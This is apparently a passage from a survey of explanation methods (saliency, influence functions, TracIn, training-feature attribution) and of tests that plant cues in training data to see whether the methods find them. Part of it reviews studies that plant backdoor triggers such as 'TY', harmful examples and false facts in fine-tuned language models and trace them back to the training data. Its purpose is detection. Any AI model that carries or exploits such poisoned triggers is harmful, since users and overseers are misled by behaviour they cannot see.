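| Chosen anchors and variants, no ratings | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% | 97.8% |
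| HILDIF with random anchors | 2.1% | 4.2% | 19.2% | 98.0% |
| Random anchors, no ratings or variants | 1.1% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 98.4% |

Using five anchors and 100 ratings raised overall accuracy substantially, from 51.1% to 60.7%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same. The classifier was still wrong about most non-entailed pairs.

The ratings made a clear difference when the anchors were well chosen, probably because they gave less weight to examples that the ranking had selected but that did not contain the shortcut. Extra training data does not explain the difference, because without ratings every example counted as a 5 and produced the maximum of 50 variants. With random anchors the ratings made little difference, probably because many of the pairs contained no clear shortcut or several at once.

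Zylberajch and colleagues found that fine-tuning on influential examples alone had almost no effect, although Guo and colleagues had gained nearly six points from it. Guo and colleagues took their anchors from HANS and repeated the selection many times, while Zylberajch and colleagues used random MNLI anchors and a single round of selection for this comparison.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from influence functions. The fast method considers only an anchor's nearest neighbors, which already have more overlap than average according to Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test. An expert might have done just as well by rating those neighbors directly, or by rating random high-overlap pairs, but the experiment tested neither. It also used only one expert, who knew which artifact to look for. Some of the gain might come from a general shift toward predicting non-entailment, because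 accuracy on entailed pairs fell by about five points.

A correction of this size does not require influence scores. After confirming which patterns BERT used, Ravuru and Srivastava trained it together with a small model that saw only those patterns. They gave more weight to examples whose label differed from the one that usually accompanies the pattern. Accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%.

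## Finding the words that make a training example influential

Pezeshkpour and colleagues propose training-feature attribution, which scores the words inside influential training examples. A saliency map highlights only words in the test input, so it cannot show a cue that the input does not contain, and an influence ranking returns whole training texts without showing which parts made them influential. In their imaginary example, a classifier wrongly labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic. A saliency map might highlight several parts of the tweet, and an influential training tweet, "shut up!", could matter because of its words or its punctuation. If "!" gets the highest score in "shut up!", the punctuation is probably what made that tweet influential.

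### The gradient of an influence score

An influence score depends on the embeddings of the words in the training example, so one can compute how fast the score changes as one of these embeddings changes. For a test input $z_t$ and a training example with text $x_i$ and label $y_i$, training-feature attribution computes

$$\nabla_{x_i} I(z_t, x_i, y_i)$$

where $I$ is the training example's score. Koh and Liang had already used this gradient to design training data that cause errors.

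The score $I$ can come from any differentiable ranking method. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried RelatIF, which normalizes influence scores, and the Euclidean distance between text vectors. They paired each with plain gradients and with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline. To get one number per word from a plain gradient, they average its entries. This average is proportional to the change in $I$ when every entry of the word's embedding increases by the same small amount, so it doesn't measure the effect of deleting the word.

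A logistic regression model based on word counts shows what such a gradient responds to. If both texts are positive and one leaves out the Hessian, the gradient of the influence score with respect to the count of word $k$ in the training text is

$$(1 - p_{\text{test}})(1 - p_i)\big[x_{\text{test},k} - p_i\, w_k\, (x_{\text{test}} \cdot x_i)\big]$$

where $w_k$ is the model's weight for the word. The first term in the brackets favors words that also occur in the test text. The second counts against words with a positive weight, because they help the model fit the training example, and examples that the model fits well have little influence.

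If the training review is "a great film", the test review is "a great cast", and the model gives "great" a weight of 2 and every other word a weight of 0, the brackets come to 1 for "a", −2.5 for "great" and 0 for "film". The least informative word therefore gets the highest score. Normalized scores avoid this because the factor $1 - p_i$ cancels out. With the gradient cosine, "film" gets a negative score, but "a" and "great" still get the same positive score. This is because the cosine measures the similarity of two lists of word counts, which, unlike BERT's text vectors, do not depend on what the model has learned.

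*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) applies word leave-one-out to the training text. It replaces a training word with an unknown-word token and subtracts the new influence score from the old one, which requires another gradient for every word. It measures influence on the saliency of a single test word, not on the loss. In one example, a classifier labelled a sentence positive because of the word "best", although the sentence only called low expectations the "best way" to enjoy the film. The training examples that influenced the saliency of "best" included "in fact, the best in recent memory". This explains the error well, but the paper gives only examples like this one and doesn't measure how often the method is right.

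### Heatmaps, counts and a discriminator

Pezeshkpour and colleagues summarize the word scores differently depending on the kind of artifact. For a pattern such as lexical overlap, a person looks at heatmaps of the training examples with the highest and lowest influence. For single words, a program can extract the highest-scoring word from each training example in the top and bottom 10% by influence, then list these words by frequency. Another option is to train a discriminator, a logistic regression model that distinguishes the most influential examples from the least influential ones by the words they contain. The words with the largest weights are the candidate artifacts. The discriminator uses only the influence ranking of the examples, not the gradients of individual words.

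The summaries are part of a procedure for finding artifacts:

1. Choose a validation set, either an ordinary one or a small set of deliberately difficult inputs.
2. Compute word scores, influence rankings and training-feature attributions for these inputs.
3. Look for single words that come up unusually often, and for patterns in the heatmaps.
4. Change the suspected feature in the validation inputs and check whether the predictions change.

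The last step is essential, because the scores only produce suspects.

### Ratings and lexical overlap

They first tried to rediscover two known artifacts. One was numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and explained its predictions for 100 test reviews that each contained a rating. A method succeeded on a review if the five words it ranked highest included a number from 1 to 10.

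For lexical overlap, they again used HANS pairs that a BERT classifier trained on MNLI wrongly labeled as entailment. Every hypothesis word in these pairs also appears in the premise, so a saliency map of the pair cannot separate shared words from others. Training pairs, however, contain both kinds of words. A method succeeded if the training word it ranked highest appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis.

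| Method | Rating in top five, IMDB | Shared word on top, HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| PMI | 20% | not applicable |
| $z$ test | 0% | not applicable |
| Gradients on the test input | 64% | not applicable |
| Integrated gradients on the test input | 78% | not applicable |
| RelatIF, all words weighted equally | 0% | 32.0% |
| RelatIF and gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| RelatIF and integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
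| RelatIF and discriminator | 48% | not applicable |
| Neighbors and gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
| Neighbors and integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Neighbors and discriminator | 99% | not applicable |

The 0% for RelatIF alone is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because with equal weights the most frequent words in long reviews rank highest, and those are presumably words like "the". A person reading the same reviews might still notice the ratings.

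The best result on IMDB, 99%, came from nearest neighbors and a discriminator, which use neither influence functions nor gradients. This result is good evidence for looking at the words in related training examples, but not for any particular way of computing influence.

The success rates also overstate how well the methods explain individual predictions. Altering the ratings had flipped at most 38% of predictions, yet the best methods listed a number for almost every review. A rating can contribute to a prediction without deciding it, but the test does not penalize a method for listing a rating that the classifier ignored. Each list also pools words from 1,000 training reviews, so the lists for different test reviews may be very similar, in which case 98 successes would be close to one finding counted 98 times.

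On HANS, RelatIF's choice of examples raised the rate from 16.7% to 32.0%, and adding gradients raised it only to 37.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding the right examples rather than the right words in them. The word scores seem to have helped much more with Euclidean neighbors, which had about as much overlap as RelatIF's top examples in the earlier retrieval test. Part of the success could still be trivial, since a highlighted "the" counts if it occurs in both sentences.

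No combination was best on both tasks. Neighbors with integrated gradients did best on HANS but found ratings in only 53% of the reviews. Someone looking for an unknown artifact therefore cannot tell in advance which combination to use.

### Punctuation in hate-speech data

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then looked for new artifacts. They trained BERT on 5,000 tweets from DWMW17, a dataset of tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier research had found that such classifiers rate tweets in African-American Vernacular English as more toxic. The researchers read the most influential tweets for misclassified examples but noticed nothing obvious.

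Leaving aside words from a hate-speech lexicon, integrated gradients on the misclassified tweets most often highlighted ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&". RelatIF with gradients produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check these, they replaced each token with the mask marker in tweets that contained it and counted how many predictions changed:

| Token | Changed predictions | Token | Changed predictions |
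|---|---|---|---|
| white | 33.3% | @ | 10.5% |
| you | 13.6% | ! | 7.6% |
| the | 12.7% | & | 7.1% |
| is | 12.5% | trash | 5.0% |
| . | 12.1% | random token | 1.8% |
| : | 11.1% | | |

All ten tokens mattered more than a random one, so the classifier seems to depend on punctuation and common words. But the check does not show that training-feature attribution works better. The six tokens from integrated gradients changed 11.2% of predictions on average. The six from the hybrid changed 13.8%, but this average falls to 9.8% if "white" is excluded.

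"White" is also a doubtful artifact. "Trash" is on the list too, and "white trash" is an insult, so masking either word could rightly change the label. The number of tweets behind each percentage is unknown, and a third would mean little if there were only a few tweets. A fairer baseline would mask a random word in the same tweets, because tweets that contain "white" may be closer to the boundary between two labels than the average tweet. None of the ten tokens is obviously specific to the dialect, so the result does not explain the bias that prompted the search.

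### Question structure in BoolQ

Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that when a model answered a question wrongly in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the most influential training examples often contained a question of the same form. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential example was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" For each test question containing "same", they trained a discriminator to separate the ten most influential training examples from the ten least influential. "Same" had one of the ten largest weights for half of these questions.

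They then rephrased every test question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" Changing it to "Is X and Y the same?" should not affect the answer, but 10% of the predictions flipped. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions flipped.

As they acknowledge, this does not fit their definition of an artifact well, because the form of the question is not correlated with either answer in the dataset. The second result is also evidence against reliance on the question's form. The classifier gave the same answer to opposite questions more than three quarters of the time, so it apparently was not sensitive enough to the words "same" and "different". The procedure did find a real defect, but probably not the one that the influential examples suggested.

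### Nine graduate students

To find out whether the methods help people, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted artifacts in IMDB reviews and asked nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning to find them. There were three kinds:

- six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" and "bizarre", inserted into positive reviews
- six common first names, such as Jacob and Emma, in place of the names in positive reviews
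- male pronouns kept only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

Each student completed three tasks, each with a different method and a different kind of artifact, paired at random. For each task, they saw explanations of ten misclassified reviews and could test their guesses by typing new texts into the classifier.

| Method | Artifacts found | Queries to the classifier | Minutes |
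|---|---|---|---|
| RelatIF | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| RelatIF and gradients | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students gave up early when they had only whole training reviews to read. The gap between this method and the other two is probably real, but the gap between those two is much less certain, because each average comes from only nine people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 14 points, nearly as large as the 15-point gap. Students also used each method on each kind of artifact only about three times, so one method may have had easier artifacts. The students using the hybrid spent about two minutes longer and made more queries, and some of their discoveries may have come from those queries.

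The students knew they were looking for individual words associated with a sentiment, and the reviews they saw were errors from a test set in which the planted words no longer predicted the label. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach. Someone already knew the artifact in the IMDB and HANS experiments, since every IMDB test review had a rating and HANS was designed to expose lexical overlap. The hate-speech and BoolQ searches started from ordinary test data, which is closer to real use, and their results were harder to interpret. An ordinary validation set may contain few errors caused by an artifact, because the artifact usually predicts the right label there too.

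### TracIn on word embeddings

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, obtain word scores by computing influence from a layer other than the last, which most fast methods use. They argue that the last layer's parameters serve almost every example, so large positive and negative influences cancel out. In their simplest case, each training text has a feature of its own and all texts share a bias, a constant added to the output. The bias starts at its best value and never changes, yet it adds to most examples' influence scores because they still have a gradient with respect to it.

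They measure this cancellation by dividing the total length of all gradient steps by the net distance the parameters moved. In a small network for classifying news, the ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. It was higher for the last layer (2,966) than for the word embeddings (1,863).

They therefore apply TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints, to the embeddings alone. BERT has 23 million embedding parameters, but a text has nonzero gradients only for the words it contains. For one checkpoint, and leaving out the step size, the influence of a training text $x$ on a test text $x'$ is

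$$\sum_{w \in x \cap x'} \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial e_w} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell(x')}{\partial e_w}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the sum covers the words that both texts contain. Each term is one word's exact share of the score.

One training comment, labeled non-toxic, opposes the predictions for two toxic test comments because of different words. The training comment contains both "lazy" and "end". For a test comment calling someone too lazy to remember anything, "lazy" accounts for −7.6 of the total influence of −9.2. For the other test comment, which also contains both words, "end" accounts for −3.12 of −3.45.

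The terms also depend on context, since the gradients pass through all the higher layers. The term for "not" is 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 between "I do not like him" and a sentence with "not only". Texts that share no ordinary words still share the markers for the start and end of the input, which can carry some influence.

Yeh and colleagues tested the rankings by removing training examples and retraining BERT. The table shows the average change in the output for the correct class after removing supporting examples, then after removing opposing ones. They removed 10 to 100 of 50,000 examples for comments and news, and 20 to 5,000 for MNLI:

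| Ranking | Toxic comments | News topics | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer | −0.008, +0.014 | −0.018, +0.033 | not tested |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013, +0.023 | −0.021, +0.028 | +0.006, +0.026 |
| Word overlap and loss gradients | −0.067, +0.063 | −0.090, +0.072 | −0.004, +0.005 |
| TracIn, ten main words per text | −0.099, +0.151 | −0.174, +0.131 | −0.198, +0.169 |

These are large effects for removing at most 0.2% of the comments or news items, and ten retraining runs per removal size make them fairly convincing for those two datasets. Shared words alone explain a good part of the advantage on comments and news but none of it on MNLI. With RoBERTa, the effects on toxic comments were much smaller (−0.038 and +0.030). Pezeshkpour and colleagues' hybrids use last-layer gradients, so a better ranking might improve them too.

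The removal test supports the ranking of whole examples, but not the way the method divides an example's influence among its words. Nobody removed "lazy" from the training comment to see whether the opposition disappeared. The method also gives credit only to words and markers that occur in both texts. It could not identify "!" in a training tweet as the reason for a prediction about a tweet without one, and it would not show that a classifier had learned to rely on word overlap from training pairs whose words differ from those in the test pair.

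Yeh and colleagues also restricted the search to the 5,000 comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment. Their method still did better than last-layer TracIn (−0.018 and +0.026 against −0.006 and +0.010), but only when they kept the embeddings fixed during training. When they didn't, removing comments based on any method's scores did not change the predictions.

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) replaces the model with a surrogate whose output is a sum of contributions from the training examples. It then traces each contribution back through the network to features of both the test input and the training example, without depending on words the two share.

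### Tokens in large language models

When a language model is trained on long documents, identifying an influential one may not narrow the search much. In a transformer's linear layers, the gradient of a document's loss is a sum with one term per token position, so the influence score also splits into one part per token.

Yu and colleagues used this split to learn why influence methods missed documents about made-up functions. In one setting with 50 documents per function and misleading documents in the same format as the questions, the gradient dot product over all tokens retrieved 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the ten highest token scores retrieved 30%, computing gradients from log-odds retrieved 35%, and combining the two changes retrieved all of them. For a document about a made-up sorting rule, switching from the usual loss to log-odds shifted the highest token scores from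 the names of the objects to the outcome that answered the question, and moved the document from rank 1,499 to rank 12 of 1,500.

The evidence for a fact can sit in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document can hide it. On a benchmark of real facts, however, using only ten tokens changed the effect of removal by at most six percentage points when the gradients came from log-odds. The right number of tokens also varied between tasks. Yu and colleagues caution that a token's share does not measure the effect of deleting it, because the network's vector at each position also contains information about earlier tokens. A highlighted token may therefore reflect the words before it.

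Kreer and colleagues, who estimate influence from randomly sampled parameters instead of the Hessian, also apply their method to individual tokens. They record the loss on every token for each sample. If the losses on two tokens rise and fall together, learning one should help with the other. In the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia, strongly related pairs included "She" and the French "elle", and "3" and "three". The method scores all token pairs at once, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for each token. The examples are plausible, but similar meaning does not prove that removing one token from the training data would change the model's prediction of the other. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) groups tokens by role, such as word endings and closing brackets, to study how influence develops.

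Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work in the reverse direction, from a generated text back to the training data. They train one copy of a model to make the text more likely and another to make it less likely, then compare the two copies' losses on the training data. Because a text's loss is an average over its tokens, the same comparison works for passages or single tokens. The score is an absolute difference, so it does not show whether a training passage supports or opposes the generated text.

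In one experiment, researchers removed the 20 to 100 top-ranked passages for each of four generated texts and retrained a small model on literary works. The loss on the generated texts rose more than when they removed passages chosen by keyword search, text embeddings or TrackStar. With only four texts, this is weak evidence even for the passage rankings, and the experiment did not test token scores.

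### Training on the highlighted parts

A more direct way to test scores within a training example is to train on only the highest-scoring parts. Bacha and George (2025) did this with small photographs in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 most supportive images from a held-out part of the training set, ranked by cosine similarity of gradients. They kept the highest-scoring pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one step on the result.

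Keeping the highlighted 20% of the pixels lowered the test loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The full images lowered it by 0.218. The highlighted pixels did significantly better than random ones when the researchers kept between 10% and 60% of the image. Scattered random pixels may differ more from the network's usual input than a connected region does, which could explain some of the gap, and a single step is a much weaker test than retraining. Still, the test checks whether the highlighted part of an example carries its influence, which the removal experiments on text left open.

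Bacha and George also added a red square to the sheep photos used to train a sheep-or-cow classifier. The classifier then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one such error, an ordinary saliency map of the test photo highlighted the sheep, while the map of the most influential training photo highlighted the square. A map of the test photo could not have shown the square because that photo didn't contain one.

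## Testing the methods on cues planted in the data

Nobody knows exactly how much a given classifier relies on a natural artifact such as "cat" in SNLI, so a low importance score for "cat" could mean either that the score is wrong or that the classifier ignores the word. Planting a cue removes most of this doubt. In part of the training data, researchers add a feature that determines the label. They then check that the trained model uses the feature and see whether an explanation ranks it first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that words people mark as evidence cannot replace this test, because they do not show what the model relies on.

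Someone might use an explanation to confirm that a model relies on a cue they already suspect, to find a cue that nobody suspects, or to certify that the model relies on no such cue. Most planted-cue tests explain only inputs that contain the cue, so they mainly test whether an explanation can confirm a suspected cue. Planted cues also tend to be cleaner than natural ones. Many are rare tokens that always predict the label, whereas a natural cue such as "cat" has its own meaning and also occurs with other labels.

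### Three kinds of cue in LSTM and BERT classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted tokens that did not occur in the original data, here written #0 and #1. They used three kinds of cue:

- Single token: #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both tokens, and the one that comes first gives the label.

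To create an example, they took a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the cue, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

They trained a Bi-LSTM and BERT on SST-2, IMDB (whose texts are about ten times as long), and Wikipedia comments labeled toxic or harmless. On test texts with the cue, every model trained with the cue was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The models had therefore learned the cue, and nothing else in these texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

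Precision is the share of the cue's tokens that a method ranks at the top, looking at one word for single tokens and two words for the other cues. The table gives the range over the three datasets. Random scores reached at most 0.10 for the LSTM:

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
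| Gradient magnitude | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of entries | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
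| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

Gradient magnitude was nearly perfect for BERT but typically found only one token of a two-token cue in the LSTM. Gradient × input always found single tokens in the LSTM and did badly on BERT. LIME was the only method that reliably found single tokens in both models.

Methods that worked on single tokens did not always work on pairs. For the token in context on IMDB, gradient × input had a precision of 0.35 with the LSTM. A reader would have had to go through an average of 212 words in its ranking to find both tokens, compared with 161 for random scores. One of the two tokens probably got a negative score, which put it near the bottom.

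These results are good evidence that gradient magnitude can confirm that BERT relies on a simple word cue. They also suggest that it could reveal an unsuspected cue, because a strange token at the top of every list would be hard to miss, although a common word such as "for" would be much easier to overlook.

### How small choices change the result

Gradient × input probably fails on BERT because of layer normalization. BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before the first layer, so shrinking an embedding by 10% hardly changes the output. Gradient × input measures the effect of this kind of small change, which is almost zero here. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would have the same problem along the whole path from the text to the baseline, and it had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine tests on BERT.

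Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length lowered BERT's precision on single tokens from 0.99 to 0.41. Positive and negative entries cancel in an average, so the gradient (3, −3) has an average of 0 despite its length of 4.2. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used averages, and Bastings and colleagues think this is why Pezeshkpour's group found only 12–13% of the single tokens planted in SST-2.

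With a mask baseline, switching integrated gradients on BERT from logits to probabilities lowered its precision on single tokens in toxic comments from 0.70 to 0.28. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. LIME was more sensitive to the number of samples. Going from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision on the same task from 0.67 to 0.98.

LIME's results also depended on how it removed words. For the token-in-context cue on SST-2, its precision with BERT was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.63 when it erased them, and 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect the unknown-word token worked better because fine-tuning included it but not the mask token. That explanation fits the earlier evidence on out-of-distribution inputs. All their figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences may not be reliable.

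They did not test word leave-one-out. The most similar method they tested, LIME with erased words, had a precision of 0.94–1.00 on BERT for single tokens and 0.58–0.78 for two-token cues. Leave-one-out might miss some two-token cues. Deleting either token breaks the cue, but the rest of the text is a real review, and about half the time its own sentiment would favor the same label. In those cases, deleting a cue token might barely change the prediction, even though the model had relied on the cue.

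### Actors' names as rare cues

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue. They changed the names in IMDB excerpts so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 as a classifier. With these names in 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the "bad" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. Putting the "good" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

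When 1% of the training reviews contained a name planted as a cue, the model misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong label. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and came with its usual label only 80% of the time.

To test explanations, Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores of the "bad" actor's name in 1,000 positive reviews with those of a random name in the same place. This shows whether a method responds to the cue or highlights any name. LIME separated the two names better than integrated gradients at the frequencies they tested.

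Eshuijs and colleagues' own method, head-based token attribution, ranked cue names above random ones about as well as LIME did, and left a wider gap between the two groups' scores. It finds attention heads whose output favors one label, then traces that output back to the tokens those heads attend to. It takes one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6, which confirms that much of the cue's effect passes through them. But they designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processes these names, so it may do less well on other cues.

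Like the tests by Bastings and colleagues, this one mostly shows whether the scores can confirm a cue someone already suspects. The researchers looked only at scores for names, whereas someone who didn't suspect actors would have to notice the name among all the other highlighted words.

### Planted examples in fine-tuned language models

The equivalent test for influence scores is whether the training examples that contain the cue rank first when the model shows the planted behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues asked nearly the same question about grammatical properties in a pretraining corpus, and Yu and colleagues asked it about made-up facts.

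In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. In 5% of the pairs, they put "TY" at the start of the instruction and changed the sentiment of the response. The models then showed the planted behavior on more than 99% of test prompts with "TY", compared with 0% for models trained on clean data.

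In separate experiments, 5% of the examples were harmful, or 10% contained a factual error, such as "Na" as the symbol for silver. The table shows what share of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted ones, as a range over the three models:

| Method | Trigger "TY" | Harmful examples | Error about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence function | 3.1–5.4% | 5.6–22.5% | 34.7–43.4% |
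| TracIn | 4.8–6.6% | 11.3–26.6% | 36.7–46.3% |
| LESS | 4.9–9.8% | 42.5–55.6% | 17.7–22.8% |
| RepT | 99.9–100% | 98.4–100% | 93.9–98.0% |

LESS adjusts gradients for the training algorithm, then compares them by cosine similarity. RepT, which the paper introduces, combines the model's internal vector for the last token of the prompt with the gradient with respect to its vector for the first token of the response. It then compares examples by the cosine similarity of their combined vectors.

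Influence functions did no better than chance on the trigger. For the error about silver, they did much better among the ten highest-ranked examples, 76–98% of which were planted. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of gradient methods partly to response length. Short responses have larger gradients, so they can dominate a ranking by dot product regardless of their content. Redundancy may also have lowered the scores, since 250 similar examples taught the models the trigger.

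The trigger test that RepT passed may also be easier than it looks. All the planted prompts began with "TY" and the clean ones presumably did not, so a method could pass by finding prompts with the same opening, whether or not those prompts caused the behavior.

In a later experiment from the same group, Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions (*Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, 2026). The training examples paired the trigger with a wrong answer in some contexts and with the correct answer in others. The model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of the prompts meant to produce it and remained about 94% accurate on the controls.

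They compared methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one here. Each method measured influence either on the average loss over the whole response or on the logit of the answer token:

| Method | Loss on the response | Answer logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.183 |
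| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 |

When TracIn used the answer logit, 94.7% of the examples in the top 5% of its ranking were harmful planted ones. Removing the top 10% reduced the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean prompts. This is strong evidence that the top of the ranking contained the group of examples responsible for the behavior.

Ranking examples by the similarity between the model's internal vectors scored 0.492, but it selected harmless examples with the trigger about twice as often as random ranking did. It was therefore partly detecting the trigger itself rather than the harmful behavior.

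The answer logit was not always the best choice. When the planted fault was a mismatched explanation instead of a wrong answer, gradient similarity scored 0.596 using the loss on the explanation but only 0.242 using the answer's margin over its strongest competitor. Choosing between them requires knowing which part of the response is wrong. These methods can help trace a fault someone has already seen, but they need a prompt that produces it.

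### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images. The tasks were to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds.

To check that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if the prediction changed for more than 85% of these images, and normal if it changed for less than 10% for each of the three cues.

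They then used three measures to compare saliency maps, which here shade pixels instead of words:

- The known-cue measure compares a spurious model's map for an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares maps from a spurious and a normal model for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a user.
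- The false-alarm measure compares maps from the two models for images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the cue as well.

Similarity runs from about 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. The results for hand X-rays were:

| Method and cue | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude, tag | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
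| Integrated gradients, tag | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gradient magnitude, blur | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, blur | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Both methods highlighted the tag but not the blur. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reveal an unknown cue, but the cause-for-concern values are hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 means the two maps look quite different. But two normal models trained with different random seeds might also produce different maps, so the measure needs that comparison as a baseline. In practice, a user usually has only one model.

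Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also see serious weaknesses in the existing tests. They argue that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, but that new techniques are needed to use the information those explanations contain.

Adebayo and colleagues also ranked training images with influence functions, which they computed for a linear model trained to imitate the network. When a test image contained the cue, spurious models had more images with the cue among their top-ranked training examples than normal models did. For test images without the cue, they compared how many top-ranked examples belonged to the test image's class and found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. In some cases, the spurious model had more top-ranked examples from the test image's class, so this check could make a defective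 model look more trustworthy.

Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants knew about the possible cues and others did not. The table shows median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies:

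| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who used TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the spurious model. SmoothGrad did make people less willing to recommend it, with a median rating of 3 instead of 4, even when they had not been told what to look for. With influence rankings, the median rating was the same for both models, so there is no sign that the rankings helped people tell them apart.

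The similarity values do not apply to text, but some of the reasons the methods failed do. A saliency map covers only the input, so a user has to examine texts that contain the cue. Lexical overlap, length and style are like the blur in that no single word represents them. Someone reading influential training texts also has to recognize what they have in common, and the students who searched for words planted in IMDB reviews rarely did.

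### Certifying that no cue is present

Certification requires a method that rarely misses a cue and enough inputs that contain one. In the experiment with actors' names, cues in only 0.3% of the training reviews did serious damage. If a cue is equally rare in the test data, 100 randomly chosen reviews have a 74% chance of not including it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 1,000 reviews, and someone would still have to notice the cue in the explanations.

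Whichever of the three kinds of score is used, failing to find an artifact is weak evidence that none exists. Deletion can give a cue a score of zero if other words support the same label. Gradient × input often missed tokens that decided BERT's prediction. Gradient magnitude was the best method for BERT, but it failed to highlight the blur in images. Influence functions ranked the examples containing "TY" no higher than chance, even though the models nearly always responded to it.

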